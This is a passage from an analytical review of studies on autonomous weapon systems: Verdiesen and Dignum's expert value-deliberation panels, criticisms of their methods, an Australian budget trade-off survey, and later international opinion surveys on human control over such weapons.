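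On the original Moral Machine, anyone could take part, invent dilemmas and share results. Verdiesen advised against opening her version to everyone at the start. The topic had already made respondents uneasy, and she feared that people would create scenes in which the drone singled out Muslims or women. She proposed starting with a password-protected site on a university server. A public version could follow, but without the tools for creating scenes or sharing results on social media. She expected the site to take at least six months to build and the study to run for another year.

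In 2018 Verdiesen, Dignum and Iyad Rahwan, who led the MIT group, ran an online survey to get a first impression of how important the six variables were. They still intended to make a prototype, but apparently nobody built it. Verdiesen's research then moved to human oversight, the subject of her 2024 doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### The expert panels

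Verdiesen's plan for oversight starts before deployment, when people turn abstract values into concrete requirements that others can later check. To find out which values to start from, she and Dignum used value deliberation, a structured discussion in which participants rank options, talk about the values at stake and rank the options again. Pigmans had developed the method, and researchers had tried it at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam in 2017. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) report the results in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, which first appeared online in 2022.

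Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online sessions. Three of the 14 were military personnel. Verdiesen and Dignum discarded the answers of two participants, one who had not completed the first questionnaire in time and one who finished the second before the discussion. Judging by the published percentages, the remaining 12 were four researchers, three employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

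Three days before the session, participants received a scenario in which an autonomous weapon protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. The weapon detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option below, then ranked the options from most to least acceptable. During the session they marked which values were relevant to each option and whether the option promoted or threatened those values. They then discussed the values and ranked the options again.

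| Option | What the weapon does | First rank | Second rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Identifies all three people as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
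| E | Makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The clearest result is that both times the group liked automatic attack less than the three options in which the weapon does not attack without permission. This does not amount to a rejection of automatic attack, because the group ranked "none of the options is acceptable" last.

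Participants chose the relevant values from a list of sixteen. Verdiesen and Dignum name eight that participants highlighted: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. The list also contained five of the nine measures from Verdiesen's earlier experiments (blame, trust, harm, human dignity and fairness), but none of them is among the eight. The eight do include accountability and control, which she had left out of those experiments. When asked what the list lacked, participants mentioned ten more values, including security, accuracy, human autonomy, the mental health of the troops and three principles of the laws of war: distinction, necessity and precaution.

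These answers suggest that the earlier experiments missed much of what specialists care about. They are weaker evidence that specialists consider dignity unimportant, since participants also named the dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that trust in the weapon's decisions is crucial, although trust is not among the eight values either. They base this on the closing discussion and the group's preference for a weapon that only gives warnings.

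A computer-vision expert thought that "99% confidence" was too uncertain, and that the figure made the system harder to understand without improving it. Military participants, who were not experts in computer vision, thought the figure made the system more reliable.

Both reactions are understandable because the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that 99 of every 100 such identifications are correct, or that the software recognises 99 per cent of group members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In the second case, if it scans 1,000 people and only one belongs to the group, it will flag that person and about ten others, so only about 9 per cent of its identifications will be right. The people in the scenario are aiming weapons at soldiers, so they are much more likely to be enemies than random passers-by, but someone who works with such software still has good reason to ask what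 the number means.

### Whether the discussion changed anyone's view

The order of the options went from A, B, E, C, D, F to A, B, E, D, C, F. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude from this one swap that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. A few participants said they had deliberately changed their order, and one said the discussion had changed how she read the options. Most said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that some of them changed it unconsciously.

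The swap is too small to support this conclusion. The group's order comes from a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. When one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between those options' totals changes by two points. If C had been ahead of D by one point, one of the 12 participants could have reversed the order.

People also give slightly different answers when they repeat a task. To separate this from the effect of the discussion, Verdiesen and Dignum would have needed a comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussing them. Even a real change might have come from the list of values that participants worked through before the discussion.

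The questionnaire printed with the article raises another doubt, because its ranking question lists the options in the same order as the final result (A, B, E, D, C, F). If participants saw them in that order, anyone who left the list unchanged would have given the final ranking. The printed order may come from a completed form, but Verdiesen and Dignum do not explain it.

They defend the sample size with information power, the idea that a qualitative study needs fewer participants when those participants hold more relevant information. They point to their narrow aim, specialist participants, good discussion and single scenario. They decided against further sessions because they thought lay people would add no useful qualitative data. They also asked four outside experts to review the results, and the two who replied found them useful for their own work.

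This is a reasonable defence of the panels as a way to collect experts' arguments. The dispute over 99 per cent, for instance, is informative even if only a few people took part in it. But the defence does not help with the claim that discussion changes views, which depends on how much rankings vary by chance. Verdiesen and Dignum acknowledge that non-experts might well rank the options differently and choose other values. They also doubt that deliberation can achieve its purpose of bringing about mutual understanding between supporters and opponents of the weapons, because the debate is so polarised.

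Other researchers have since cited the panels as an example of value deliberation. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, a 2025 paper on a healthcare app, see an advantage in the method because participants can propose their own values without bias from an existing list. This is true of the method in general, but Verdiesen and Dignum gave their participants a list and asked for missing values only at the end.

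### Boshuijzen-van Burken's criticism

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken of the University of New South Wales in Canberra has discussed this work in more detail than most. In *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems* (2023), she credits Verdiesen with first suggesting value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons, and sees the surveys as a possible first step towards using the method with the people who develop these weapons. She objects that some of the nine "values" are only factors related to values. She doesn't say which, though anxiety and expectations are obvious candidates. However, she repeats the mistaken claim that respondents found all nine important.

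Her main criticism is about the convoy story. She argues that soldiers who have been on a mission may feel threatened as soon as they read about a fast car approaching from behind a mountain range, while the scene is remote to the average Dutch citizen. Soldiers and civilians would then be reacting to different situations despite reading the same text.

This is a good reason not to compare the two groups' scores directly. It is less of a problem when comparing versions of the story within one group, because the car appears in every version. Boshuijzen-van Burken also seems to assume that the civilians were ordinary Dutch citizens, but they were either ministry employees or Mechanical Turk workers. For workers living in the United States, the scene was probably just as remote.

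In *How to Engage the Public* (2015), published two years before Verdiesen's thesis, Jason Millar and AJung Moon raised a broader concern that questions about one specific use of a weapon can bias surveys meant to inform the general debate. They were especially worried about stories that arouse moral emotions and descriptions that make a robot seem human. Verdiesen's story has both, since children die and the drone "deliberates", but in Studies 1 and 2 she could measure only the effect of the humanlike description.

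Boshuijzen-van Burken considers the expert panels' data highly valuable, but points out that no lay people took part and that professional experience influenced the values the panels chose.

### The Australian study of trade-offs

In 2024 she and her colleagues published a study that put the choices to lay people. The researchers objected to surveys like Verdiesen's because respondents who rate things on a scale never have to give anything up. Every value seems important in the abstract, so people may overstate how much they care about each one. The objection applies only partly to Verdiesen's experiments, which did not ask how important each value was.

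The researchers surveyed 1,980 Australians between March and May 2023, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education. Each respondent improved the design of two autonomous systems, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. Every feature had a price, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of the options.

The submarine could detonate a mine on its own if it was at least 99 per cent certain that it had found one. Respondents could spend money on human control, better sensors, extra batteries or more parts made in Australia and allied countries. They were least likely to spend it on human control. Of the respondents, 31 per cent left the submarine fully autonomous and 61 per cent chose the smallest increase in human control, which required permission whenever the submarine was less than 99 per cent certain. Another 7 per cent chose to require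 permission every time or picked the still stricter setting.

The drone had hit its intended target in 98 per cent of cases. Respondents could buy any of seven features, and the shares for six of them were:

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
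| Attachment for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Ability to operate in a swarm | 10% |

The researchers then looked for groups of people who made similar choices. Nobody in the largest group, 58 per cent of the sample, paid for human-assisted decision making on the drone, while almost everyone in the smallest, 19 per cent, did. In their written explanations, many people wanted human control where mistakes could kill someone and worried less about a submarine far from other people. The researchers conclude that the public values human control but values other things, such as reliability, as much or more.

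That does not quite follow from the numbers, because choices made on a budget also depend on prices. Someone might think human control matters most and still buy a cheaper feature that seems better value. Respondents also understood the features differently from the researchers, who had included video recordings to represent accountability. People mostly wanted the recordings to settle disputes about what had happened or to improve the drone. Some chose the emergency communication system with bushfires in mind.

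When asked directly, 54 per cent of respondents supported autonomous systems that select and attack targets, and 33 per cent did not. This is more favourable than Verdiesen's low ratings would suggest, but her respondents had just read about the deaths of five children. The study did not offer dignity as a design feature, so it does not test her most disputed finding.

The Australian researchers also note that Verdiesen and colleagues found the opposite of what Arai and Matsumoto found when they surveyed attitudes to autonomous weapons in 2023. They suggest that the lack of trade-offs may be the reason. But neither survey made respondents weigh trade-offs, so this alone cannot explain the difference.

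### Surveys by other researchers

The most relevant experiment on dignity is American. In *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka examined three concerns that might turn people against autonomous weapons: accidents, uncertainty about who is responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Support depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated systems. The researchers found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity are more likely to oppose the weapons.

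This is compatible with Verdiesen's finding that civilians surveyed online rated the two kinds of drone about the same on dignity, and it gives little support for the idea that dignity is common ground. But the two experiments measured different things. A person can believe that a weapon violates human dignity and still support its use because it protects soldiers.

The finding about errors also suggests another explanation for Verdiesen's results on support and trust. Her story gives no error rate for either drone. Respondents who assumed that the autonomous one made more mistakes would trust and support it less, even if they had no moral objection to a machine that decides to kill. *Algorithmic Aversion* does not resolve the disagreement between her samples over blame, because it treats responsibility as a possible reason to oppose the weapons, whereas she asked whether the drone itself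 was to blame.

*Mind over Metal* (2026), by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, partly meets Verdiesen and colleagues' call for research outside the West. The experiment surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

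Verdiesen had expected people in Asia to see the weapons differently, and the higher support in China fits that expectation. The similar reactions to risk suggest that people's reasoning may differ less than their overall support. The experiment also found that the enemy's identity had no significant effect. This addresses the possible objection that Verdiesen's story inflated approval by making the driver a known insurgent, as earlier studies might have done by often using terrorist targets.

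In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), Paul Lushenko reports a March 2021 survey on what makes drone strikes seem legitimate. The survey did not test autonomous weapons. He argues that the public considers both whether armed forces use drones tactically or strategically and whether the limits meant to protect civilians are unilateral or multilateral. The story in Verdiesen's survey describes a tactical strike and mentions no such limits, so her respondents' low ratings may not apply to strikes under stricter rules.

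*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) describes the largest recent survey, which Jungherr carried out with Adrian Rauchfleisch and Antonia Schlude in January 2026. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differ in whether they are lethal and in how much they leave to the machine. This design makes it possible to separate unease about autonomy in general from unease about machines that kill, which Verdiesen could not do because every drone in her experiments killed people.

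All four of these surveys sampled the general public, so they can support or weaken her conclusions about civilians, but they do not test whether soldiers see the weapons differently.
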